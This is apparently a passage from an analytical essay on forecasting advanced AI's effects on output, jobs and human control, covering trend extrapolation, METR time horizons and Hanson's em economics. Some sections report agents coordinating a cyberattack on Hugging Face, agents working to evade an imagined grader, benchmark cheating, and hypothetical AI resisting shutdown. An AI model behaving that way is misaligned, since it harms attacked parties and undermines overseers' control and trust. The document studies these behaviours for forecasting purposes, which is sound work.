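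They then applied the hull test to one of the most popular questions in political science, how democracy affects a country. A hypothetical switch to autocracy in Poland in 1990 was inside the hull because similar countries had been autocracies, but the same switch in Canada in 1996 was outside it. When they switched every full democracy to autocracy and vice versa, only 28.4% of 5,814 cases (each a country in a particular year) fell inside, so many researchers had apparently been extrapolating without realizing it.

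### Moving a result to a new place

Sometimes researchers can correct for differences between an old setting and a new one. In *External Validity* (2014), Pearl and Bareinboim, computer scientists then at the University of California, Los Angeles, imagine a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results a doctor wants to use in New York, where people are older. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the doctor can take the effect at each age from Los Angeles and weight it by New York's ages:

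P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over all values of z

Here y is the outcome, z is age, and do(x) means an experimenter imposes treatment x instead of letting people choose it. The asterisk marks the new city.

The *transport formula* works for AI too. Suppose that in a trial, a coding assistant introduces a serious bug in 1% of routine tasks and 5% of hard ones. If a tenth of the trial's tasks are hard, the overall rate is 1.4%. At a firm where half the tasks are hard, the formula gives 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 5% = 3%.

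But suppose that 40% of the firm's tasks are routine, 40% are hard, and 20% consist of supervising a hundred other AI agents for a week, which nobody tried in the trial. The routine and hard tasks contribute 0.4 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.4% to the overall failure rate. The failure rate for the supervision tasks is unknown, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 2.4% to 22.4%. Running the original trial on a million more tasks would not narrow that range.

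Statisticians have met the same problem in medicine. In *Transportability without positivity* (2023), Zivich, Edwards and colleagues took the data from a real trial of text messages inviting people to get tested for sexually transmitted infections, and removed all the women. Among the men, 53% of those offered a home testing kit got tested within six weeks, compared with 21% of those offered a walk-in appointment. They then tried to predict the effect at a simulated clinic where 57% of patients were women.

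Researchers with data only on men could restrict the question to a clinic's male patients, but the clinic still has to decide what to offer women. They could also ignore gender, or use outside knowledge about how women might respond, with a range of values to reflect their uncertainty. Zivich and colleagues point out that ignoring gender amounts to assuming that the difference between women and men is exactly zero, even though it adds nothing to the data. Someone who applies today's failure rates to advanced AI "because that's the data we have" is making an equally strong assumption. Outside knowledge worked well in Zivich and colleagues' example, but only when it was accurate, and nobody has comparable knowledge of advanced AI.

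The formula can also fail when every value of z is familiar. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the researchers recorded language skills instead of age. If New Yorkers acquire those skills earlier in life, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with equal skills may differ in age and so respond differently to the treatment. The same problem can arise with test scores for AI systems. Weighting by test score would treat two models that score 80% on a programming test as alike, even if one programs well and the other was trained on data that included the answers.

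### Agents in groups

Most tests and logs cover one AI agent at a time, so they provide little data on how agents behave in groups of different sizes. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability and intended to keep them isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of them communicated through a shared message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

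The agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. METR judges that the group reached milestones that single agents of similar ability probably could not have. Testers who examined the agents one at a time would not have seen any of this, however many tests they ran, because each agent would have had no other agents to cooperate with.

The incident also undermines the rule of three, which assumes that trials are independent. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it, and their decisions were not independent. When agents influence each other, a thousand runs without a failure may be closer to a single run as evidence of safety, and a failure can spread to hundreds of agents in an afternoon.

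METR did not assess whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. The incident shows that large groups of agents can behave in ways no one would expect from records of single agents, but it does not show how often they will.

### When the rules change

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that it is naive to predict the effects of a new economic policy from historical patterns alone, an argument now known as the *Lucas critique*. People formed the habits behind those patterns under the old policy and may change them under the new one. Similarly, if guards have kept thieves away from a bank, a manager who looks only at its record of no robberies might wrongly conclude that the guards are a waste of money.

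A company could make the same mistake with AI. Suppose it watches its AI agents closely for a year, finds no misconduct, and stops watching. That record is evidence of how the agents behave under supervision, which they no longer have.

In the July incident, METR found that the agents wrongly believed an automated grader would check how they had reached their answers, and they put much of their joint effort into getting around this imaginary check. They would have acted differently if they had held a different belief about the grading, so a cheating rate measured under one grading system may not hold under another.

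The Lucas critique applies to employment as well. Economists have decades of data on what people do after losing a job. A model fitted to those data might predict that a certain share of laid-off accountants will retrain for other office work. But if AI has taken over that work too, few will have reason to retrain. Students will choose different degrees, firms will design jobs differently, and governments will respond, perhaps with taxes on AI or payments to people without work. The outcome could be better or worse than the historical pattern suggests. For example, a government facing mass unemployment might be far more generous than it has ever been to workers laid off in a factory closure.

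Lucas wanted economists to model people's goals and constraints, which a change of policy leaves mostly intact, and use them to predict how people would behave under the new policy. This is hard to do with people, and harder with AI systems because researchers do not have a reliable account of the systems' goals.

### What would justify a transfer?

Taken too far, these objections would rule out learning anything from experience, because all induction extrapolates from observed cases to unobserved ones. Every new AI model differs from the ones before it, yet people sensibly expect it to write fluent English because the last one did. Some properties of AI systems also change smoothly from one generation to the next, which makes them easier to predict than cheating rates.

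The hull test is also very strict. With dozens of variables, almost any new case, even an ordinary one, will fall outside the hull. King and Zeng (2009) accept in a reply to critics, *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, that their test may be too conservative when a researcher's assumptions about the shape of the curve are correct, but add that researchers are usually not certain of those assumptions. Being outside the hull is therefore a reason to ask what supports the extrapolation, though sometimes the support is good.

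Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers would rather list what might go wrong, which makes them look prudent, than state the assumptions under which a result would carry over, which invites criticism. They hold that to justify applying a result from one population to another, researchers must know which processes make the two populations differ and which work the same way in both.

Nuclear engineers have used evidence about a reactor's parts to estimate the chance of accidents that had never happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 did this. Its engineers broke a catastrophic failure down into smaller events, assigned a probability to each, and combined the probabilities according to how one event could lead to another. The method depends on being able to list the ways a reactor can fail. Jackson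 and colleagues think it fits the most advanced AI systems poorly, because nobody can list in advance the ways a general-purpose system might fail in an open-ended environment.

Researchers could still learn why particular failures happen. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on small tasks is a sign of worse behavior when more is at stake. That could be right if training has taught the model to get high scores by any means, since it would then do the same on important tasks, but it could be wrong if the model cheats only when a task looks trivial. Researchers could test these explanations by changing the training or raising the apparent stakes and checking which explanation predicts the result. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants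 AI companies to log incidents systematically and find out how training and deployment led to the worst ones. If the logs also counted uneventful runs and real opportunities to misbehave, they would provide the denominators that today's collections lack.

A record of correct predictions about new models would help too. Researchers could predict how a new model will behave using only older models, publish the prediction, and then run the test. Anyone who had predicted Gemini 4 Neon's cheating rate from Gemini 3.8 Flash's would have been far off. A method that predicted several generations in a row correctly would deserve some trust for the next one, but less if the jump were much larger than any it had been tested on.

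Finally, testers can collect some of the missing observations by running agents in large groups and for longer periods, in well-isolated environments, before companies do so with real customers. In the example with four systems, if testers added one at (6, 5), then (8, 6) would still be outside the hull, but much closer to it.

This approach will help forecasters more with some parts of the running question than with others. For output, they can measure how much time AI saves on a growing range of tasks and reweight the results for firms with a different mix of work. For employment, the most important missing cases are whole economies in which laid-off workers have few human jobs to move to, and testers cannot create those in an isolated environment. For human control, the most important one is an AI system with a real opportunity to prevent people from shutting it down, and testers can only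 approximate it with weaker systems and staged opportunities.

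## How far can trend lines be extended?

On some tests, the best score achieved by any available AI model has risen at a fairly steady rate for years. Forecasters can measure that rate and assume it will continue, a method called *trend extrapolation*. It requires no theory of why AI improves, and anyone can check the forecast later.

### From stopwatch to trend line

METR, which ran the programming trials, also tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete on its own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) explains this measure, called the *time horizon*.

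The researchers began with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, and timed people doing them. Picking out a particular type of file from four file names takes a person about 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes 8 hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, and the researchers took the average time of the successful ones as the length of each task. (They had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves.)

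AI agents then tried each task about eight times. For each agent, the researchers fitted a curve that relates its chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and turns zero into 50%. The agent therefore succeeds half the time when t equals h, so h is its 50% time horizon. The other fitted number, β, determines how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

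Finally, the researchers plotted the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and drew a straight line through them. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and its o3, from 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

An AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, and their success rates vary between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

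A 50% success rate is also a low standard for most work. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter than those for 50%, though they doubled at about the same rate. If the fitted curve holds at higher success rates, a model whose 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon has a 99% horizon about 200 times shorter than its 50% horizon. For o3, that would be about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

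### Which doubling time?

METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January. On the old set, horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, or every 165 days counting only models from 2023 onwards. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's current estimate for the period since 2023 is about 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158 days.

The difference between seven months and four is small on a chart of past models but grows quickly when a forecaster extends the line. An AI with a horizon of one hour today would reach:

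| Doubling time | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 hours | 11 hours | 35 hours |
| 4 months | 8 hours | 64 hours | 512 hours |

One forecaster expects that after three years AI will be able to do a week's work, while the other expects three months' work. Even for a forecaster who accepts the current estimate, its confidence interval gives a wide range after two years, from about 25 to 130 hours of work.

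The recent rate is more relevant if something about AI development has changed, but it is based on fewer models. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the January revision, argues that the change is real but temporary. It predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. A company can multiply its spending on reinforcement learning many times over only while that spending is a small part of its budget.

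At least one careful forecaster has already relied too heavily on the long-run rate. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast of the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026. The long-run rate implied a little under 20 hours, which the forecaster raised to 24 in case progress had sped up, giving a 20% chance to anything above about 40. Then METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after its predecessor, and the 24-hour forecast began to look too low.

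It may be hard to find out how low. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because its test set has too few tasks that the best models fail.

### A jump in November

AI researchers call a standard test a *benchmark*, and say that it *saturates* when the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI finds that this tends to happen within one to three years. It tries to avoid running out of hard tasks by putting dozens of benchmarks on a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, using models that have taken several of them to link the easy tests to the hard ones.

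The record score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). Epoch AI puts the rate for models without this ability at 6 points a year. In June 2026 the record was 162, and extending the 14-point line to early November gives about 168. According to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, the record is now 174, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached in November. That is about 6 points above the line, which would have taken about five more months to reach 174.

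Measurement error probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the leading models in June extended only about 3 points either way. But a single jump can't show whether the slope has changed or the next few models will fall back to the trend line.

A change in slope can cause a much larger forecast error than a single jump. In June 2024, before reasoning models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record at 130. A forecaster who extended the trend of 6 points a year from there would have expected about 144 by November 2026, 30 points too low. The forecaster could not have known from the earlier scores that a new kind of model was coming.

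The index rises in a straight line while time horizons grow exponentially, but the two series do not conflict. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* takes the logarithm of METR's horizons before looking for a change of pace, so steady doubling counts as constant progress. Two people looking at the same models can disagree about whether AI is "accelerating" only because they measure progress differently, one in hours and the other in doublings.

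### How wrong have past trends been?

Other technologies have longer records. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for how wrong an extended trend is likely to be, then tested it on the costs of products from transistors to beer. In many technologies, costs fall by a roughly constant percentage a year. Farmer and Lafond describe this as a random walk with drift:

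yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation s. A shock in one year carries over into every later year, so the cost does not tend to return to its old trend line.

Suppose a forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends the trend t years ahead. The t shocks still to come contribute s²t to the variance of the error. The estimate of μ also has an error, with variance s²/m. That error grows in proportion to t, so it contributes s²t²/m. Together, these give

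variance of the error = s²(t + t²/m)

With five past changes, the variance one year ahead is s²(1 + 0.2), and the typical error is its square root, about 1.1s. Ten years ahead, the variance is s²(10 + 20) and the typical error is about 5.5s. The forecaster also has to estimate s from the same five changes, which doubles the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated s, at every distance.

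For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond estimate that s is 0.15. A ten-year forecast from five yearly changes would therefore have a typical error of 0.82 on the logarithmic scale, so the forecast price could easily be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. With all 33 changes in their data, that factor falls to 1.7.

The formula also shows roughly how far a trend can be extended. The two terms are equal when t equals m, and beyond that point, error in the estimated slope matters more than all future shocks combined. METR's trend since 2023 rests on less than four years of data. Even if the true slope never changes, a forecast that extends this trend past about 2030 depends mainly on having estimated the slope correctly.

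Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making forecasts from various past dates, up to 20 years ahead, using only the six most recent years of costs at each date. They did this 6,391 times across 53 technologies. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula implied, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it implied. Shocks in successive years tend to go in the same direction, so they cancel out less than independent shocks would. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the formula fitted well. Beyond about 11 years, costs fell somewhat more slowly than the trends implied.

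This is an impressive result for a method that ignores everything about a technology except its past costs. But Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs were not clearly falling, including nuclear power. They chose using the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. They report that their basic results do not depend on which data they include, but the test is still better evidence about technologies that keep improving than about how often improvement stops.

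Applying the formula to AI would probably widen METR's forecasts. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a time horizon of one month of work (167 hours) and got a central date of mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They fitted a regression line, which treats each model's distance from the line as temporary. Farmer and Lafond found that a random walk predicted technology costs better than a regression line on average, especially over short periods. If time horizons also follow a random walk, errors accumulate and the interval should be wider. Kwa and colleagues warn that their interval leaves out most of their uncertainty, which is about whether the trend will change and whether the tasks resemble real work.

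Checking one trend against another may add little confidence, because both can be wrong in the same way. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared forecasts that extend costs over time with forecasts that tie costs to how much an industry has produced. In the vast majority of cases, both methods erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. Trends in AI could also fail together. If companies cut their spending on chips, time horizons and the Epoch index might both grow more slowly, and their earlier agreement would not have helped anyone predict it.

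### Ceilings that nobody can see yet

Every exponential trend in a finite world stops eventually, and forecasters would like to know when. The data usually can't tell them until late. Imagine a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year, and another that follows an S-shaped logistic curve with the same start and a limit of 1,000:

L(t) = 1,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 2⁻ᵗ)

| Year | Doubling without limit | Logistic with limit 1,000 | Difference |
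|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | factor of 2 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | factor of 34 |

Someone with five years of data would have to measure to within 3% to tell the curves apart, and estimates of time horizons are nowhere near that precise. If the limit were a million instead of 1,000, the curves would still agree to within about a tenth of a percent after ten years.

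One reason METR does not fit a logistic curve to time horizons is that it has seen no slowdown, and without one, tiny changes in the data would change the estimated ceiling enormously. This is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from the curve, but it is not evidence that there is no ceiling.

Forecasters can look for limits in the resources that AI development uses. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes a study, commissioned by Google DeepMind, that extended trends in computing power, electricity and training data to 2030 and concluded that the likely bottlenecks could be overcome. This is better evidence than the smoothness of the curve that the trend will continue for the next few years, but a company that could find enough electricity for 2030 might still run short by 2040.

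The trend could also bend upwards. Kwa and colleagues expect slower growth in computing power to slow the growth of time horizons, but they think AI that automates AI research would probably speed it up. An AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, and a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity on a definite date. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, but AI had barely begun to automate research by then.

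### The case for extending them anyway

Defenders of trend extrapolation can accept all of this and still reply that simple trends often predict better than expert judgment. Farmer and Lafond point out that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. Experts tend to share the same information, follow one another's opinions and sometimes have a financial interest in the answer. A trend rule can also be wrong, but anyone can test it on old data and measure its typical error.

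In one small example from AI, extending the trend line looks better than relying on experts' forecasts. On April 20, 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute began asking experts how long it would be at the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Less than three weeks later, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Doubling every 129 days from the same starting point gives about 5.9 hours by the end of the year.

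But if 80% horizons double every 204 days, the rate Kwa and colleagues originally found, they reach 3.6 hours, almost exactly what the experts said. The experts may have been extending this older trend themselves. A forecaster still needs judgment to decide which trend to extend and from what date, because fitting the curve more carefully can't settle those choices. Farmer and Lafond recommend using trends and experts side by side.

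### From test scores to jobs and control

All of this concerns how well a trend forecasts future test scores. To answer the running question, a forecaster also has to work out what those scores imply for output, employment and human control.

Benchmark scores can change for reasons little related to ability. Scores may flatten because the test has no hard questions left, or rise because answers leaked into the training data or developers optimized for the test. Sarma and colleagues report evidence of leaked answers across widely used benchmarks. Cheating can also raise scores. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of the apparent successes on METR's tasks longer than eight hours.

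Even an honestly measured score depends on the choice of tasks and people. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the employees who maintained it. AI's success rate was about what the contractors' times would predict, and lower than the employees' times would predict. A two-hour horizon measured against contractors might therefore correspond to 7 to 24 minutes of work by someone who knows the project.

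METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the whole result. But Kwa and colleagues found that agents improved at a similar rate on the messier tasks, so messiness may delay the trend's effects without stopping the trend.

AI abilities are also uneven. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that AI can quickly do some tasks that would take a person an extremely long time, yet struggles with some simple spatial reasoning. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. An average across these tasks can obscure how well AI does the one an employer needs.

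The Remote Labor Index tests AI on complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 achieved that 16.1%, about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.8 (8.3%) and two and a half times that of GPT-5.5 (6.3%), though its lead on the Epoch index was small (162, against 158 and 159). GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on the Epoch index but lower on the freelance projects.

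Epoch AI also tested six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that top the Epoch index.

A smooth trend in ability could also have an abrupt effect on employment. If a job has ten steps that must all go right, and errors are independent, an AI that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the job only 11% of the time. At 95% per step it will complete the job 60% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. An employer might have no use for the first AI but replace most of the staff with the third. Employment figures would then show no change for years, followed by a sharp fall, while test scores rose steadily.

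In practice the fall might never happen, because people could check the AI's work after each step or move to jobs that the AI can't do. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs.

It is uncertain whether more capable agents would make human control easier or harder. An agent that can carry out a month-long project could also carry out a month-long plan to avoid being shut down, but people could use equally capable agents to watch it. Kwa and colleagues say they cannot rule out that AI with a one-month horizon could cause catastrophic harm. Their trend line can be used to estimate roughly when such a system might exist, but not how likely it would be to cause that harm.

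## What can economic and social theory say about a world without precedent?

Suppose a bridge opens between the mainland, where a loaf of bread costs $3, and an island whose only bakery charges $8. An economist who has never seen the island can predict that its bread will get cheaper. If crossing the bridge adds $1 to the cost of a loaf, the bakery will lose most of its customers at any price much above $4. The economist takes a mechanism that has worked in many other places (people buy the cheaper of two similar things) and works out what follows when one condition changes.

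Theorists can treat advanced AI the same way. They assume that prices, competition and incentives will keep working, change their assumptions about what machines can do, and work out the consequences for output and jobs. They need no observations of the new situation, but they can go wrong by leaving something out, just as a forecast for the island could be wrong if it overlooked the chance that the council would ban mainland bread.

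### From copied minds to wages

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) applies this method to a whole society. He assumes that engineers can scan a human brain and run a working copy of it, an *em* (short for emulation), on a cheap computer. An em has the skills and habits of the original person, and its owner can copy it or run it at a different speed. Hanson also assumes that engineers don't understand brains well enough to redesign ems beyond a few tweaks, and that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability. He then applies standard results from economics, physics and other sciences to this scenario, usually assuming competitive markets with little regulation.

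One of Hanson's main conclusions is that wages fall to roughly what it costs to keep an em running. He had already derived this in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), using the example of a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of a lawyer who is now an em. The copy needs no childhood or law school, so it can start earning at once. The lawyer agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. Nobody has to give the copy money, because it can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages.

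As long as lawyers earn more than her minimum, she has the same reason to make another copy. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers their pay, and she stops only when pay has fallen to her minimum. Other lawyers can't keep wages up by refusing to copy themselves, because a few willing ones can supply the whole market. If accountants still earn more, some copies will borrow money to train as accountants.

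Training costs little per worker, because one em can learn a job before its owner copies it. Hanson gave Gizmodo a formula for the wage in each job:

wage = cost of renting and running the hardware + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies)

Suppose the hardware for each em costs $50,000 over its career, and training costs $1 million in total. Each em has to earn $150,000 to cover its costs if there are ten copies, but only $50,010 if there are 100,000.

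Hanson estimates that by the time companies have scanned about 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful tweaks, almost all wages will be within a factor of four of the cost of the hardware an em runs on. Skilled ems would then cost about as much as unskilled ones, so employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors, according to a passage that Econlib quotes. Ordinary humans could no longer earn a living, but they would own much of the land and shares from which the em economy grew, and most could live as comfortable retirees. Output would soar, but people's safety would depend on ems continuing to respect their property.

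The argument holds only if enough ems agree to be copied and do not band together to keep wages up. Governments could also restrict copying, though Hanson thinks this would require strong global coordination and a lot of surveillance.

Hanson explained on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that he expected ems to arrive before other human-level AI because he thought ordinary AI would take centuries at past rates of progress. That expectation now looks wrong, because AI agents complete programming tasks that take people many hours, while nobody has emulated a human brain. But the wage argument applies to any workers that companies can copy cheaply and that compete with one another. AI agents could fit that description without anyone having to ask for their consent.

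Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar argument about AI. If the number of AI workers grows much faster than the number of factories, roads and machines, each additional worker produces less, and wages fall. In a common textbook model, output is proportional to capital^0.35 × labor^0.65. If AI workers as good as people multiply the labor force by 100 and capital stays the same, output rises about 20-fold, while the wage falls to about a fifth of its original level. The gains go to the owners of the AI and the factories. If capital also grows 100-fold, the wage returns to its original level, so a forecaster has to estimate how fast people and machines could build factories.

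### What Hanson's critics dispute

Hanson expects an em economy to double about once a month. One of his reasons is that a 3D printer can already print about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks. He also extrapolates from earlier jumps in growth, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry.

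Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), calls these arguments "astoundingly weak". Caplan points to hundreds of possible bottlenecks, such as zoning rules, scarce resources and crucial tasks that ems do badly and slow-moving humans must do instead. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the annual growth rate. Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that people could have raised the same objection before farming or industry, and that a city or nation that removed the obstacles might quickly dominate the others. This is a good answer to the claim that the bottlenecks could never go away, but it doesn't show that the economy would double in a month rather than, say, five years, which would still be far faster than today.

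Caplan also asks why employers would copy ordinary personalities when they could choose the most docile workaholics. If they did, he argues, most of what Hanson says about em life would be wrong. Scott Alexander similarly expects employers to remove whatever distracts ems from work, such as sexual desire. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson answers that breaks, wandering thoughts and friendships help people work well, and that the most productive people alive are not robot-like.

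Caplan then checked claims from five randomly chosen pages of the book and called it "80% wrong". Hanson's tally, in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, leaves out a few quotes that he thinks Caplan misread or could not judge. Of the remaining 19, Caplan disputed 12, or 63%. Six of those disputes concerned a single premise about motivation, whether ems would be robot-like, and without them the figure would fall to 31%. The percentages are rough because Caplan picked the quotes and Hanson did the counting. The wage argument is more reliable than the details of em society because it holds whether workers are docile or independent.

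Caplan uses Hanson's own assumptions to question whether humans would keep control. Fast ems would live through thousands of years in one human year. If each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and 100 generations passed in a human year, the chance of a seizure that year would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Hanson replies that he offered only "a reasonable hope" that ems would leave people alone, and that he can say little about what happens after the em era, which might last a year or two. The 0.5% is made up, but the calculation shows that a small risk in each em generation could add up to a large risk within one human year.

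### When some of the work is free

Caplan's point about bottlenecks can be put into numbers. Imagine an economy that needs ten tasks in equal amounts, with ten workers on each. AI starts doing five of the tasks for free. The 50 freed workers move to the other five tasks, which now have 20 workers each, so the economy produces twice as much. In general, if tasks are needed in fixed proportions and freed workers move to the ones that are left, making a share f of the tasks free multiplies output by

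1 ÷ (1 − f)

Output doubles if AI makes half of all tasks free, rises 10-fold at 90%, and rises 100-fold at 99%. Going from 90% to 99% therefore multiplies output by as much as the first 90% did, so a forecast that AI will do "most work" is too vague to show how much output would rise.

Until every task is automated, everyone in this economy keeps a job, and pay rises along with output. With 99% of tasks automated, workers earn 100 times what they did at the start, because the remaining tasks limit total output. At 100%, employers no longer need them. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* describes a similar reversal in a growth model where computers first raise wages by making human work more valuable and can later lower them by replacing it. Rising wages in the early years of automation would therefore be weak evidence about what happens to wages later.

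If workers can't move, the five remaining tasks still have ten workers each, so output doesn't rise, and half the workforce is unemployed.

Tasks can also replace one another to some extent. For example, a hospital with unlimited free diagnosis might need fewer surgeons because doctors catch diseases earlier. Economists measure how easily tasks replace one another with a parameter, ρ. When ρ is negative, tasks mostly depend on each other, and the further it is below zero, the closer they are to being needed in fixed proportions. If a share f of tasks becomes free and unlimited, output is multiplied by (1 − f)^(1/ρ) when workers stay in their current tasks and by (1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1) when they move to the tasks that still need them. Epoch AI's economic model, described in *GATE* (2025), uses ρ = −0.65 by default.

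| Share of tasks free | Fixed proportions, workers stay | Fixed proportions, workers move | ρ = −0.65, workers stay | ρ = −0.65, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 1 | 10 | 35 | 345 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 | 1,200 | 119,000 |

A 119,000-fold rise in output is unrealistic because the formula assumes an unlimited supply of every free task, while AI runs on a limited number of chips. The formula also ignores capital. With the textbook exponents above and no new factories, a 10-fold rise in effective labor would raise output only about 4.5-fold.

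Even so, the table shows that output depends heavily on ρ, which nobody knows precisely. GATE's users can set it anywhere from −5 to −0.2. If half the tasks are free and workers don't switch tasks, output grows by a factor of 1.15 when ρ is −5 and 32 when ρ is −0.2.

### How fast would it happen?

A 10-fold rise in output would mean growth of 26% a year over ten years, but less than 5% a year over fifty. The formula does not include timing, so forecasters need another model to estimate it.

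Tom Davidson (2023), then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, modeled how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. That depends on how much more computation the hardest tasks need than the easier ones, and on how quickly developers get it. Davidson counts *effective* computation, which includes better algorithms as well as more chips. If the hardest tasks need 10,000 times as much, and effective computation grows 10-fold a year, the transition takes four years. It goes faster if AI takes over some of the research on chips and algorithms, as it does in his model. Davidson's median estimate was about three years.

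GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) adds the rest of the economy. Investment pays for chips and research, which increase effective computation. That lets AI do more tasks, which raises output, and part of the output goes into further investment. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest at each step to maximize consumers' long-run benefit.

The speed of automation in GATE depends mainly on the *FLOP gap*, which is essentially Davidson's ratio between the computation needed for harder tasks and for easier ones. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation.) If the gap is small, AI takes over a large share of tasks soon after it reaches a threshold, but if the gap is large, the process can last decades. Both models also depend heavily on the total computation required to automate everything, and researchers have measured neither quantity.

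Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that under GATE's default settings, growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks. For growth to pass 30% a year, AI must automate roughly 50 to 70% of them. They then made the model more pessimistic by assuming that developers capture less of the value of their research, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and workers cannot change tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year by the time AI had automated 40% of tasks.

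Potlogea and Ho find it hard to understand economists who are confident that growth won't surge, and they are equally critical of people who are certain it will. In their simulations, growth can be very fast even when bottlenecks between tasks are fairly strong. But the default settings also give growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely, and an ideal investment in AI of $25 trillion in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Assuming that developers capture less value and investors are less certain lowered the ideal investment only to about 15% of output. Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons why real investment is so much lower but can't identify the main one.

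One reading is that the world is investing far too little in AI. GATE's planner chooses the investment that would be best for consumers, so companies can invest less without refuting the model. On that reading, though, the growth figures aren't predictions, because they depend on investment that companies aren't making. Epoch AI tells users that GATE's results depend on the model's assumptions and are not Epoch AI's own forecasts.

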